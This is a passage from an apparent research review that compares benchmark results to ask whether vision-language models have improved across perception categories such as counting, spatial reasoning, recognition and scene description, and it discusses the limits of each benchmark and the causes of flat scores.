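Google's models improved on cultural concepts, from 30.0% for SigLIP to 41.9% for SigLIP 2, but both scored below Apple's DFN, at 55.0%. Even the cultural loss, then, isn't a decline within one line of models. Cultural scores among B/16 models from 2023 ranged from under 30% to 65.5%, so the choice of models can easily outweigh any effect of the year.

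Tschannen and colleagues had tried to improve cultural coverage by taking 10% of SigLIP 2's training pairs from non-English web pages. In their own tests, a larger version of SigLIP 2 scored 55.2% on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, compared with 52.1% for SigLIP. That gain is smaller than the one on OODConceptBench.

Most of the progress since 2021 remains when comparing models of equal size. SigLIP 2 beat CLIP B/16 by 12 to 27 points in five categories, but it scored 4.5 points lower on cultural concepts and about the same on fine detail, so the claim that all seven categories improved does not hold. On the full set, which the researchers didn't filter by how well images matched their concepts, SigLIP 2 was 9.8 points worse on cultural concepts and 1.0 point worse on fine detail.

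On fine detail, SigLIP 2 scored 28.0%, only slightly above the 26.9% for CLIP B/16. The two best B/16 models from 2023 scored about 36%, so models of this size can improve more at fine detail than SigLIP 2 did.

### Problems with the recognition score

A higher score on OODConceptBench may not always mean better recognition. Tschannen and colleagues found that increasing SigLIP 2's resolution from 224 to 512 pixels raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 81.2% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects. The same change lowered its score on the harder set of OODConceptBench from 54.4% to 48.9%. The original SigLIP shows the same pattern between 224 and 384 pixels.

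The threshold rose from about 0.129 to 0.137, which makes every concept harder to recognise. This is a simpler explanation than sharper images helping with common objects and hurting with rare ones, though that might also be happening. Most of the ordinary images used to set the threshold are only 28 to 96 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 512 pixels may affect their similarity scores. The study didn't test this.

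SigLIP 2 also beat DFN on all five standard tests for which Tschannen and colleagues list scores for both models at B/16 size. The gains ranged from 0.2 points for finding the right photograph for a caption to 10.4 points on ObjectNet, a test of recognising objects in unusual positions and settings. In the larger size, though, DFN was 4.9 points better at matching captions to photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. DFN had an advantage on that test because Fang and colleagues had tuned their data filter on COCO captions. These results also suggest uneven progress, but not a decline in most areas.

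Some images in the harder set may not show the concept they are supposed to. The researchers removed unusable files by hand but left irrelevant search results for the later filters. The last filter kept images that matched their concept poorly, which would include irrelevant ones. A better model would correctly reject these images, but the test would count this as a failure. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how high a perfect model would score.

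### A decade of scene descriptions

Murlidaran and Eckstein tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. Half were photographs chosen at random from COCO, and half were film stills that research assistants picked because understanding them required reasoning about complex behaviour or social interactions. In one example, a boy laughs and cries out as a nurse gives him an injection. A model from 2017 described it only as "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man".

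The four older models were captioning systems that combined an object detector with a text generator. The five newer ones were general-purpose generative models, from GPT-4 and Gemini to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The researchers asked the newer models for a one-sentence guess at what was happening.

They also collected 20 human descriptions of each image. Another 50 people voted for the best ones, and the description with the most votes became the standard for that image. Each model's score was the cosine similarity between its description and the standard. The researchers compared these scores with those of the four best and four worst remaining human descriptions.

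On the COCO photographs, the older models' descriptions were about as good as the worst human ones. On the film stills, they were much worse. The newer models' descriptions were close to the best human ones on both sets.

A study that used only COCO would therefore have found much less progress, because the older models could already describe many of its simple scenes fairly well. The film stills also had an advantage over OODConceptBench's harder set because people chose them for their content, without using a model's scores, so the selection wasn't biased against one particular model.

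The newer models might have seen the films during training. To check, the researchers tested them on 100 similar images that had never been online. The newer models again performed almost as well as people, while OFA, the only older system tested on these images, did much worse.

### Five types of error

The study also looked at what went wrong in each description. An object counted as relevant if it was in the image and the standard description mentioned it. The five types of error were:

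- Detection: the model leaves out a relevant object because it hasn't noticed it.
- Recognition: the model notices an object but identifies it as something else, such as a doorway as a mirror.
- Scene understanding: the model recognises a relevant object but leaves it out of the description.
- Hallucination: the model mentions something that isn't in the image and isn't a mistaken name for something that is.
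- Spatial dependence: the model's description depends on different parts of the image from those that matter to people.

For the older models, the researchers could check the object detector's output to see which objects it had found and how it had labelled them. The newer models don't provide this information, so the researchers asked them questions instead. If a model's description left out something a person was holding, the researchers might ask whether there was an object in the person's hands, and then what it was.

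A question like this tells the model where to look, so it may find an object it missed at first. The researchers would then count a scene-understanding error instead of a detection error. This makes it hard to compare individual error types between generations, but it can't explain why detection, recognition and scene-understanding errors all became rare together.

To measure spatial dependence, the researchers covered about a third of each image, in three different positions in turn. They collected new descriptions from people and models and calculated how much covering each area changed the descriptions. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions most but covering the right side changed the model's most, the model and people depended on different areas. They counted an error when the correlation between the model and people was more than two standard deviations below the average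 correlation among people.

The newer models made almost no errors of the first four types. Spatial dependence errors became less common on the film stills but remained noticeable. On the COCO photographs, they were about equally common in all nine models.

By the definition used here, spatial dependence looks like the only flat category, at least on simple scenes. But the measure is very noisy because each correlation is based on only three numbers per image. Two unrelated sets of three numbers correlate more strongly than 0.9, positively or negatively, about 29% of the time. A model that used the same areas as people could therefore still show some errors, so the remaining errors may partly be noise.

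Spatial dependence errors also did the least harm. Average similarity to the standard was 0.71 for descriptions without errors, 0.56 for those with spatial dependence errors, 0.47 for those with scene-understanding errors and about 0.4 for those with any of the other three types. Murlidaran and Eckstein linked the remaining errors to Rosenberg and colleagues' result on affordances, but the link is weak, because a model can depend on a different part of the image and still describe the scene correctly.

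### Why the conclusions differ

Murlidaran and Eckstein's study spans eight years and a complete change in how models work, while the decline reported in OODConceptBench occurred between two successive families of the same kind of model. Scores on OODConceptBench also rose substantially in most categories over four years, so the two studies disagree less about change over long periods than their conclusions suggest.

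The description study can't show whether progress has continued since the change to general-purpose models. The first of these, GPT-4 and the original Gemini, already came close to the best human descriptions. That left little room for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 to score higher, even if they were better.

The tasks also test different abilities. A one-sentence description can be excellent without naming a rare object, counting anything or judging a distance. Missing a detail isn't an error if the standard description doesn't mention it. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn that their results don't mean models have reached human level on all visual tasks, and they point to weaknesses that others have found in counting, orientation and spatial relations. OODConceptBench tests one specific concept per image, and a model gets no credit for understanding the rest of the scene.

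The OODConceptBench study tested no generative models, so it is also unclear how far its results apply to them. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 generative models with contrastive methods on ten image collections. The generative models were better at naming what was in an image without a list of options, but CLIP, a contrastive model, was still ahead when it could choose from a fixed list.

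## What successive models have scored on perception and spatial tests

Public tests cover newer models than most of the studies above, though the scores often come from different testers. The table gives an earlier and a later score for seven of these tests.

| Test | What it tests | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Expert knowledge | 68.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 82.0% (Kimi K3, November 2026) | – |
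| CharXiv Reasoning | Complex charts | 69.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.5% (Kimi K3, November 2026) | – |
| BLINK | Basic perception | 73.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026) | 95.7% |
| ClockBench | Reading clocks | 13.3% (best at launch, 2025) | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High, March 2026) | 90.1% |
| BabyVision | Early visual skills | 49.7% (best at launch, January 2026) | 55.1% (Kimi K3, November 2026) | 94.1% |
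| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Intuitive inference | 30.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | 93.1% |
| Sophon | Pure geometry | 74.8% (GPT-4o) | 81.4% (GPT-5.4) | 84–94% |

The BLINK scores come from Wizwand's leaderboard page *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*. The Kimi K3 scores come from *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models from Chinese developers. Kimi K3 was the best of the four on all three tests, but stronger models exist, so the Kimi K3 rows probably understate progress.

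Different testers can report scores several points apart on the same test. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.8% on MMMU for Gemini 3 Pro, while Stanford HAI reports 88.2% for the best model of February 2026. The Humanity's Sixth Sense and Sophon rows avoid this problem because in each case one team tested both models.

Perception has improved at least as much as expert knowledge on these tests. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose by 13.7 points on BLINK, 13.0 on MMMU-Pro and 11.8 on CharXiv. BLINK includes tasks such as finding the point in one photograph that matches a marked point in another. The newer model made 52% fewer errors than the older one on BLINK and about 40% fewer on the other two.

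MMMU can no longer measure much progress. Zhan and colleagues' four models scored between 84.3% and 86.4%, close to the best human expert's 88.6%. MMMU has also never tested vision alone. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that a model could score 42.9% without the images.

Perception tests still vary much more in difficulty. The same four models scored 85–90% on MMVP, a set of questions about deceptively similar photographs, but only 8–13% on ZeroBench, which its 2025 paper described as impossible for the models of the time. How good or bad models seem at perception therefore depends heavily on the test.

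### BabyVision at launch

Chen and colleagues wanted to test skills that children develop before or alongside language. They defined 22 task subtypes, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standardised tests of visual development, and chose four or five example images for each. They then searched the web for similar images and found about 4,000. Annotators discarded those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, then wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each of the rest. The test included only questions whose answers two experts agreed on, which left 388.

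Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. The other models in the main comparison scored between 12.4% and 30.2%.

Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also took a 20-question version. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. All the children came from one school population, so the age comparisons are only a rough guide.

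The line-tracing result mentioned earlier is less dramatic than it first appears, because this subtype seems to have only nine items, judging by the sizes of the categories and the steps between scores. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3%, which would amount to seven or eight correct answers, and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%.

Gemini also lost its advantage on a similar task, "connect the lines", in which the model must match the two ends of a winding line. Gemini scored 13.2%, while GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%. Results from only one of these subtypes would therefore be misleading about which model was better at following lines.

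Every model did poorly at counting the blocks in a picture of a three-dimensional stack. People scored 100%, while the best model in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 20.5%. A version of Qwen3-VL in the paper's appendix scored 21.2%, but with about 22 items, the difference is less than one correct answer. Models also did poorly at finding two identical figures among many similar ones, with a best score of 26.5%. People scored 80% on this task, which they also found harder than most of the others.

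Some models did comparatively well on patterns with a clear rule. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both scored 67.9% on logic patterns, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 scored 70.0% on rotation patterns. Chen and colleagues think models put an image into words before reasoning about it, and so lose details that are hard to describe, such as the exact curve of a line. This would explain why models did better when a rule was easy to state, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

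### BabyVision since launch

Zhan and colleagues ran the test again ten months later. The table compares the average score of their four models with the scores of two models from the original study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, which was the best of the models with downloadable weights.

| Category | Items | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, launch | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, launch | Four-model average, November 2026 |
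|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 163 | 92.3% | 53.7% | 23.3% | 42.3% |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 94.6% | 43.4% | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 94.7% | 46.2% | 20.9% | 39.7% |
| Pattern recognition | 51 | 97.8% | 53.9% | 29.4% | 64.1% |

(Gemini's scores for fine discrimination and spatial perception are recalculated from its subtypes, because the original table seems to have swapped them.)

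Scores appear to have risen in all four categories. The November average was higher than Qwen3-VL's launch score by 19 points in both fine discrimination and spatial perception, 23 in tracking and 35 in pattern recognition. Tracking, where many models had scored zero on one subtype, rose slightly more than fine discrimination and spatial perception.

Individual product lines improved by similar amounts. Qwen rose from 22.2% to 47.2% overall with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and GLM rose from 17.6% with GLM-4.6V to 40.5% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The old and new models may differ in size and price, so the comparisons are not strictly like-for-like. Both gains are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about one or two points.

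Progress beyond Gemini 3 Pro Preview is harder to judge. In November, only Kimi K3 beat its overall score, by about five points. But the leaderboard site LLM Stats lists the older Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% on *BabyVision*, 13 points above Kimi K3. An older model is unlikely to beat its successor by that much, so the two were probably tested under different conditions. For example, only one may have been allowed to use tools.

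When Zhan and colleagues changed only the size of the images shown to the models, BabyVision scores rose by 15 to 24 points. Some of the weakness that Chen and colleagues found may therefore have come from how the models received the images, and comparing two BabyVision scores means little unless the settings match.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Unlike BabyVision, which covers things that are visible in the image, Humanity's Sixth Sense covers things that people infer from it, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. It has 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with video. Guo and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and Elorian, tested 25 models on it in October 2026.

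The models answered in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, marked an answer correct only if it met every requirement on a list. Judges from two other companies agreed with Claude Opus 5 more than 95% of the time. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 53.6% to 6.6%, so models could not do well by guessing from the wording of the questions.

The 25 models include several from the same product lines, so the results show how scores on each type of task changed between releases. The table gives the gain in percentage points for four of these lines.

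| Product line | Overall score | Time and causes | Physical and spatial | Social | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol, 5.6 to 6.1 | 30.0% → 46.6% | +16.6 | +19.5 | +9.1 | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus, 4.8 to 5.5 | 23.5% → 44.6% | +16.9 | +18.4 | +20.6 | +32.1 |
| Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.8 | 32.6% → 41.6% | +7.7 | +5.9 | +8.2 | +17.0 |
| Muse Spark, 1.2 to 1.3 | 24.5% → 37.4% | +16.0 | +13.9 | +4.6 | +16.1 |

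Scores rose on every type of task in every model line. This is some of the best evidence that newer models are improving across the board, because one team tested all the models on questions that no developer had seen. Abstract tasks, such as working out a hidden label from the labels around it, gained the most in three lines and almost the most in the fourth, while social tasks gained the least in two.

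The smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% intervals for overall scores are three or four points either way, and the intervals for a task type that makes up a quarter of the tasks would be about twice as wide. Reasoning settings also changed in two of the model lines. Claude Opus 5.5 ran at a slightly lower setting than Opus 4.8, and Muse Spark 1.3 ran at a higher one than its predecessor.

Not every release brought a gain. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% overall, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored 22.4% on social tasks, down from GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.3%. The next release, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 15 points higher overall. Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-6 Luna did no better than GPT-5.6 Luna.

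The test also includes tasks on affordances, where Rosenberg and colleagues thought models were not improving. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 56% of them, slightly above its overall score. Most of these tasks are about whether something is possible, such as whether an object will fit, and they have definite answers. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how closely models' suggestions resembled people's, so the two results don't conflict.

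GPT-6 Astra was the better model overall, but it solved 22% of a related group of tasks about what a person or object can physically reach, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. The group seems to have only about 27 tasks, but the gap is still too large for chance alone to explain.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% were failures of "latent inference", or working out something the image doesn't show, such as a person's motive or what happened earlier. Only 5% were reasoning failures, where the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

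The researchers counted the most common single cause, missing a decisive visual cue (21%), as latent inference. It could arguably count as perception, which would raise perception's share of the errors to about 74%. With either count, better reasoning alone would fix few of the errors.

Misjudging which way something faces is still a common source of error, as it was in the study of gaze. It caused 12% of all errors and 42% of those on tasks about what will happen next. These figures pool 24 models, so they don't show whether the newest ones make this mistake less often.

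### Sophon and pure geometry

A model can often guess the answer to a spatial question from general facts about objects. For example, cups usually stand on tables, so a model may not need the image to answer a question about where a cup is. To prevent this, *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses images that contain only blue and red points on a grid. The two sets of points form the same pattern, but one is shifted, rotated or scaled relative to the other.

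The questions come in four kinds:

- Are the two sets aligned?
- Which way should the red points move to match the blue ones?
- Which of two images shows the better alignment?
- By how much should the red points move, turn or change size?

On the first three kinds, GPT-4o scored 74.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.6%. Thirty untrained people scored 84–94%. Several small models with downloadable weights scored about 50%, roughly chance, even though they score 85–94% on older spatial tests that show ordinary objects.

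OpenAI's score rose by 6.6 points in the roughly two years from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which is slow compared with the gains on most of the tests above. But GPT-4o already scored well above chance, and GPT-5.4 is only three points below the lower end of the human range. Release date also predicted rank poorly, since the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is older than GPT-5.4.

Progress varied by type of question. The three best models matched or slightly beat people at judging whether the points were aligned, but did worse than people on the other types. When asked about the amount of rotation, GPT-4o answered 45 degrees 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at judging amounts, at least for scaling, where its estimates on a circular grid correlated at 0.86 with the right answers.

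Rotation was the hardest change for the smaller models too. Gazak and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The larger one correctly answered 91.5% of questions about shifts along a line but only 48.2% of those about the direction of rotation, no better than guessing.

Grok 4.20, released in 2026, scored 49.8% overall, no better than chance, because it kept giving the same answer. Its score improved when the researchers made its word choice more random, so the settings caused at least part of the failure. This one result could make spatial ability appear to stall when scores are tracked by release date.

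### Recognising rare things

WorldVQA tests whether models can recognise things, including rare ones. Zhan and colleagues' four models scored 27.7%, 32.4%, 44.8% and 50.2%. The same models scored within about two points of each other on MMMU, which tests general expert knowledge, so such knowledge does little to predict how many rare things a model will recognise.

The low scores probably reflect missing knowledge more than blurred detail. Resizing the images, which helped a lot on BabyVision, changed WorldVQA scores by between −2.9 and +0.8 points. If a model has never learned the name of a plant or a building, a clearer picture won't help it give the name.

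We can't tell from these results whether newer models are getting better at WorldVQA, because all four are recent. It is an undetermined category.

Models show a similar weakness on specialised images. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 34 visual abilities. On microscope images of tissue, the six models scored between 14.1 and 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialised model and 82.0 for people. Some could find the cell nuclei and trace their outlines but had trouble telling different types of nuclei apart.

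### Categories that were stuck and then moved

Earlier models were well known for failing to read clocks and count objects. In June 2026, *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not, while Google's Gemini models still could not. But it judged the geometric reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 to be about as good as a young child's.

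Rasheed and colleagues' results from September suggest that this judgement soon became outdated. Each score below combines items from one or more public tests. The study's tests include BLINK, BabyVision, ZeroBench and BlindTest, a set of simple geometric puzzles from a 2024 paper that described vision-language models as "blind".

| Ability | Best of the other five models | GPT-6 Astra | People |
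|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and charts | 91.7 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in images | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 89.1 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or several views | 77.2 | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic | 67.5 | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine discrimination | 77.0 | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 80.3 | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 72.7 | 77.0 | 98.9 |
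| Microscopy and pathology | 23.1 | 23.8 | 82.0 |

GPT-6 Astra matched people at spatial reasoning in two dimensions and came within five points of them in three dimensions. Its lead over the other five models was largest in visual logic and three-dimensional reasoning, which researchers had often described as weak areas for models, and it had almost no lead in microscopy. Because the other models come from different developers, the lead shows how far the best models have advanced rather than how much one product line improved.

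The human scores come from the original tests and aren't available for all of them, so small gaps between people and models in this table may not mean much. The gaps in recognition and microscopy are too large to explain this way.

*HumanSightBench* includes both GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for mirror perception rose from 50.0% with Sol to 79.7% with Astra, and the score for colour perception rose from 37.2% to 65.4%. In the visual tracking category, the score for recognising contours rose from 24.6% to 68.9%, but the score for visual reasoning rose only from 40.6% to 50.0%. The visual reasoning subtype seems to have 32 items, so its gain is about three correct answers and could be due to chance.

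Models are getting better at counting, but their scores depend on what they have to count. On *HumanSightBench*, the score rose from 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In Rasheed and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting. The two results are compatible if *HumanSightBench* has more crowded or confusing images.

When counting, models also tend to give the usual number instead of the number shown. Zhan and colleagues included VLMsAreBiased, a test with pictures that contradict familiar patterns, such as a shoe logo with an unusual number of stripes. The four models scored between 43% and 62% on it. Gazak and colleagues cite an estimate that about three-quarters of models' errors on such pictures match the familiar answer.

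OpenAI's previous upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, brought smaller and less even gains. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists both models' scores on PerceptionBench, which tests ten perceptual abilities. Scores rose by 10.9 points for locating objects, 8.7 for fine-grained recognition, 7.8 for judging relations between objects, 6.7 for depth and 6.6 for counting, but only 1.4 for comparing objects and 1.2 for identifying their attributes. The last two gains are too small to show whether those abilities are flat across generations, since scores from one more model could easily show a trend in either direction.

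Models have improved a lot at reading clocks, tracking lines and contours, and reasoning about space in two dimensions since testers described them as weak at these tasks, though they remain far worse than people at reading clocks. The strongest case for a lack of progress is specialised recognition, where six leading models all did badly, but there are no scores for their predecessors to confirm this. Models barely improved at judging gaze between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and this ability should be retested on current models.

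### Why new tests make models look weak

New tests usually show models far behind people, partly because researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass. Suppose a model scores 90% on nine visual skills and 30% on a tenth. A researcher who wants to learn something new will build a test of the tenth. The 30% score is accurate for that skill but a poor guide to the model's vision in general.

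Researchers who combine existing tests make similar choices. Rasheed and colleagues preferred tests that current models had not mastered. This is sensible for a study of remaining weaknesses, but it lowers the average score. Some test designers also remove individual questions that models get right, which biases a trend in the way described earlier.

Neither BabyVision nor Humanity's Sixth Sense seems to have filtered its questions in this way. People, not models, decided which questions to keep, but their rules favoured those on which people agree. Guo and colleagues began with 3,466 tasks and kept 15% of them after three rounds of review that removed any task without a unanimous answer. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also raises the human score by removing questions on which people would have disagreed, which widens the gap between people and models.

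Scores that start low can rise quickly, and some of the rise may come from training aimed at the test. Once a test is public, developers can collect similar examples and train on them. When Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,400 extra puzzles, its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Gazak and colleagues trained small models on only about 1,000 examples, which raised their Sophon scores from near chance to roughly the level of the leading models.

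Models that Gazak and colleagues trained only on points in a square grid got no better at the same kinds of question about points in a circular grid. A higher Sophon score could therefore mean that a model has learned to answer Sophon questions without getting better at other spatial tasks.

Humanity's Sixth Sense and HumanSightBench each gave a new test to older and newer models at the same time, so the newer models' gains can't be the result of training on the test questions, although developers may have trained on similar tasks. The gains on BabyVision since January are more doubtful, because its questions were public while developers were working on the later models.

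## Experiments on what moves a category

Because a new release usually changes several things at once, its date can't show why a category improved. Some experiments change one thing at a time, or come close to it. Their results bear on three explanations for a flat category:

- **Missing data.** The pictures and captions that models learn from seldom contain the information the task needs.
- **Weak image encoding.** The image encoder loses the relevant detail before the language model can use it.
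- **Too little training on the task.** The model receives the detail but has had little practice in using it to answer this kind of question.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions. If data are missing, a larger model trained on the same data shouldn't improve much. If the encoder loses the detail, training the rest of the model shouldn't help. If the model lacks practice, a modest amount of training on the task should raise its score quickly.

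### Model size

In 2024, size seemed to help with most visual tasks except those that involve relations and reasoning. *UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 VLMs, most of them contrastive, on 53 public tests. Among models trained on the same 400 million image–text pairs, going from 86 million parameters to a billion improved performance by 3.4% on relations and reasoning and by 17.4% on other tests, such as object recognition. Training the same model on 1,000 times more data also barely improved performance on relations and reasoning.

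Typical scores on many of the reasoning tests were close to chance, where a real improvement may not show. Still, the result fits the missing-data explanation, since the larger models and larger datasets used the same kind of captions.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, found a similar split among generative models. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities that children develop at different ages, gave them to 230 models and, for each ability, fitted a line relating score to model size. The last column of the table compares each early ability's gain with the gains for the three late ones.

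| Ability | People | GPT-4o | Gain with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | 85.7% | 87.2% | Smaller |
| Knowing that objects stay whole as they move | 78.9% | 63.4% | Smaller |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.1% | 52.9% | Smaller |
| Understanding space | 75.6% | 68.0% | Smaller |
| Seeing past changes in appearance | 90.7% | 81.2% | Not clearly smaller |
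| Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | Smaller |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 92.0% | 43.1% | Negative |
| Knowing that quantities survive a change of shape | 88.9% | 70.0% | Smaller |
| Sorting things into classes and subclasses | 71.9% | 57.5% | Not clearly smaller |
| Understanding intentions (late) | 82.0% | 85.2% | – |
| Mechanical reasoning (late) | 87.7% | 77.5% | – |
| Using tools (late) | 91.9% | 96.9% | – |

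The larger and smaller models in this comparison often came from different developers, so their training also differed. On taking another person's viewpoint, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 28.9%, while InternVL3-78B-Instruct, which is almost the same size, scored 70.8%. The gap suggests training matters far more than size for this ability.

Some correct answers also came from familiar patterns. For 45 questions, Li and colleagues altered the picture so that the opposite answer became correct. Several of the largest models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures and worse than chance on the altered ones.

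Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, isolated the language model's effect more cleanly by building four VLMs with the same image encoder and training data, varying only the language model's size, from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion. Performance fell by 48% at locating objects in a picture and by 38% at judging which pictures look alike, but only slightly on science questions. They then split the work between two models, one that described the relevant visual details in text and another that answered from that text. Shrinking only the first model lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on familiar types of task.

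The training data covered all the tasks and every version started with the same encoder, so neither missing data nor a weak encoder can explain these drops. Endo and Yeung-Levy think that, with the same training, a small language model can't learn as many ways to extract visual details as a larger one. Their result also shows that size helps with more than knowledge and reasoning, at least among small models.

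The benefit for perception may shrink as models grow. In *Visual Room 2.0* (2025), perception scores rose only from 0.80 to 0.84 between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, while scores for "cognition", meaning understanding beyond what is directly visible, rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The paper attributes this to a bottleneck in perception. But the larger model made 20% fewer errors in perception and 29% fewer in cognition, which is a much smaller difference than the one in points.

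### When a larger model does worse

A larger model sometimes scores lower than a smaller one from the same family. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for such cases among 19 models from four families. They counted a case if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in a subtype with at least 20 questions.

A smaller version of a model outscored a larger one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. This happened in 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK, the test of basic perception, and 1.5% on a test of diagrams. One of the largest reversals was in choosing the missing piece of a picture, where the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 32-billion one scored 62%. Molmo 2 showed the same pattern, with 79% for its 4-billion version and 59% for its 8-billion one.

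The total number of cases is weak evidence of a general problem. The smaller model was ahead at the 5% significance level in only 133 comparisons, or 1.3%, and chance alone could produce up to 5% of comparisons like this if size made no difference. The missing-piece result is stronger evidence because it appeared in two model families. But models in a family can also differ in training data and image encoder, and all of them had to answer without reasoning first, so the cause may not be size.

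Santelmo, Wei and colleagues reported similar reversals in July in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026). Their 235 questions came from students at EPFL, a Swiss university, who tried in October 2025 to find problems that people found easy but leading chatbots got wrong. In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 122 billion parameters scored 10 to 14 points lower than the one with 35 billion on several kinds of abstract reasoning, including logic and arithmetic. The 397-billion version recovered some of the loss but didn't beat the smallest of the three.

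Many of those questions had no image, so the drops may have little to do with vision. On the 43 or so questions that combined an image with text, the three Qwen models scored 47.1%, 48.8% and 48.3%, in order of size. The standard errors are about seven points, so the scores don't show whether size has an effect. In the Gemma 4 family, image scores rose from 18.0% for the smallest model to 40.7% for the 26-billion-parameter model. But the larger Gemma model was about eight points worse on one subtype of the same test, ignoring irrelevant information.

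Scores rose more across successive OpenAI releases than with larger Qwen models. GPT-5 scored 37.8% on the image questions and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. Some of that gain probably comes from the students keeping problems that the chatbots of October 2025 had failed. Counting objects remained difficult for every model, with a best score of 57% on 21 questions.

### What captions leave out

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that captions omit affordances because people don't write down the obvious. The same tendency, called reporting bias, could affect several other categories. It works like this:

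1. A person writes a caption to tell others something worth knowing about a picture.
2. The caption leaves out whatever seems obvious or beside the point. For a photograph of two pets, "a cat and a dog" will do, because "a cat to the left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters. Hardly anyone lists the animals that aren't there.
3. Developers collect billions of these captions. A larger collection has more captions of every kind, but phrases such as "to the left of" remain just as rare in proportion.
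4. A model trained on the collection sees many examples that connect "dog" with a picture of a dog, but few that connect "left of" or "not" with anything visible.

In February 2026, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues tested this explanation in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They searched training collections for keywords to do with space, number, negation and time, then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many described something visible in the picture. A search for "right of", for example, also finds "right of way". In the table, the first figure is the percentage of texts with a keyword, and the second is the estimated percentage that used it to describe something visible.

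| Skill | LAION-2B (captions from the web) | COCO (captions by paid annotators) | LLaVA-1.5's training data | Molmo's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Time | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, more than all the spatial keywords together. But 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million examples, so the model does have some examples to learn from.

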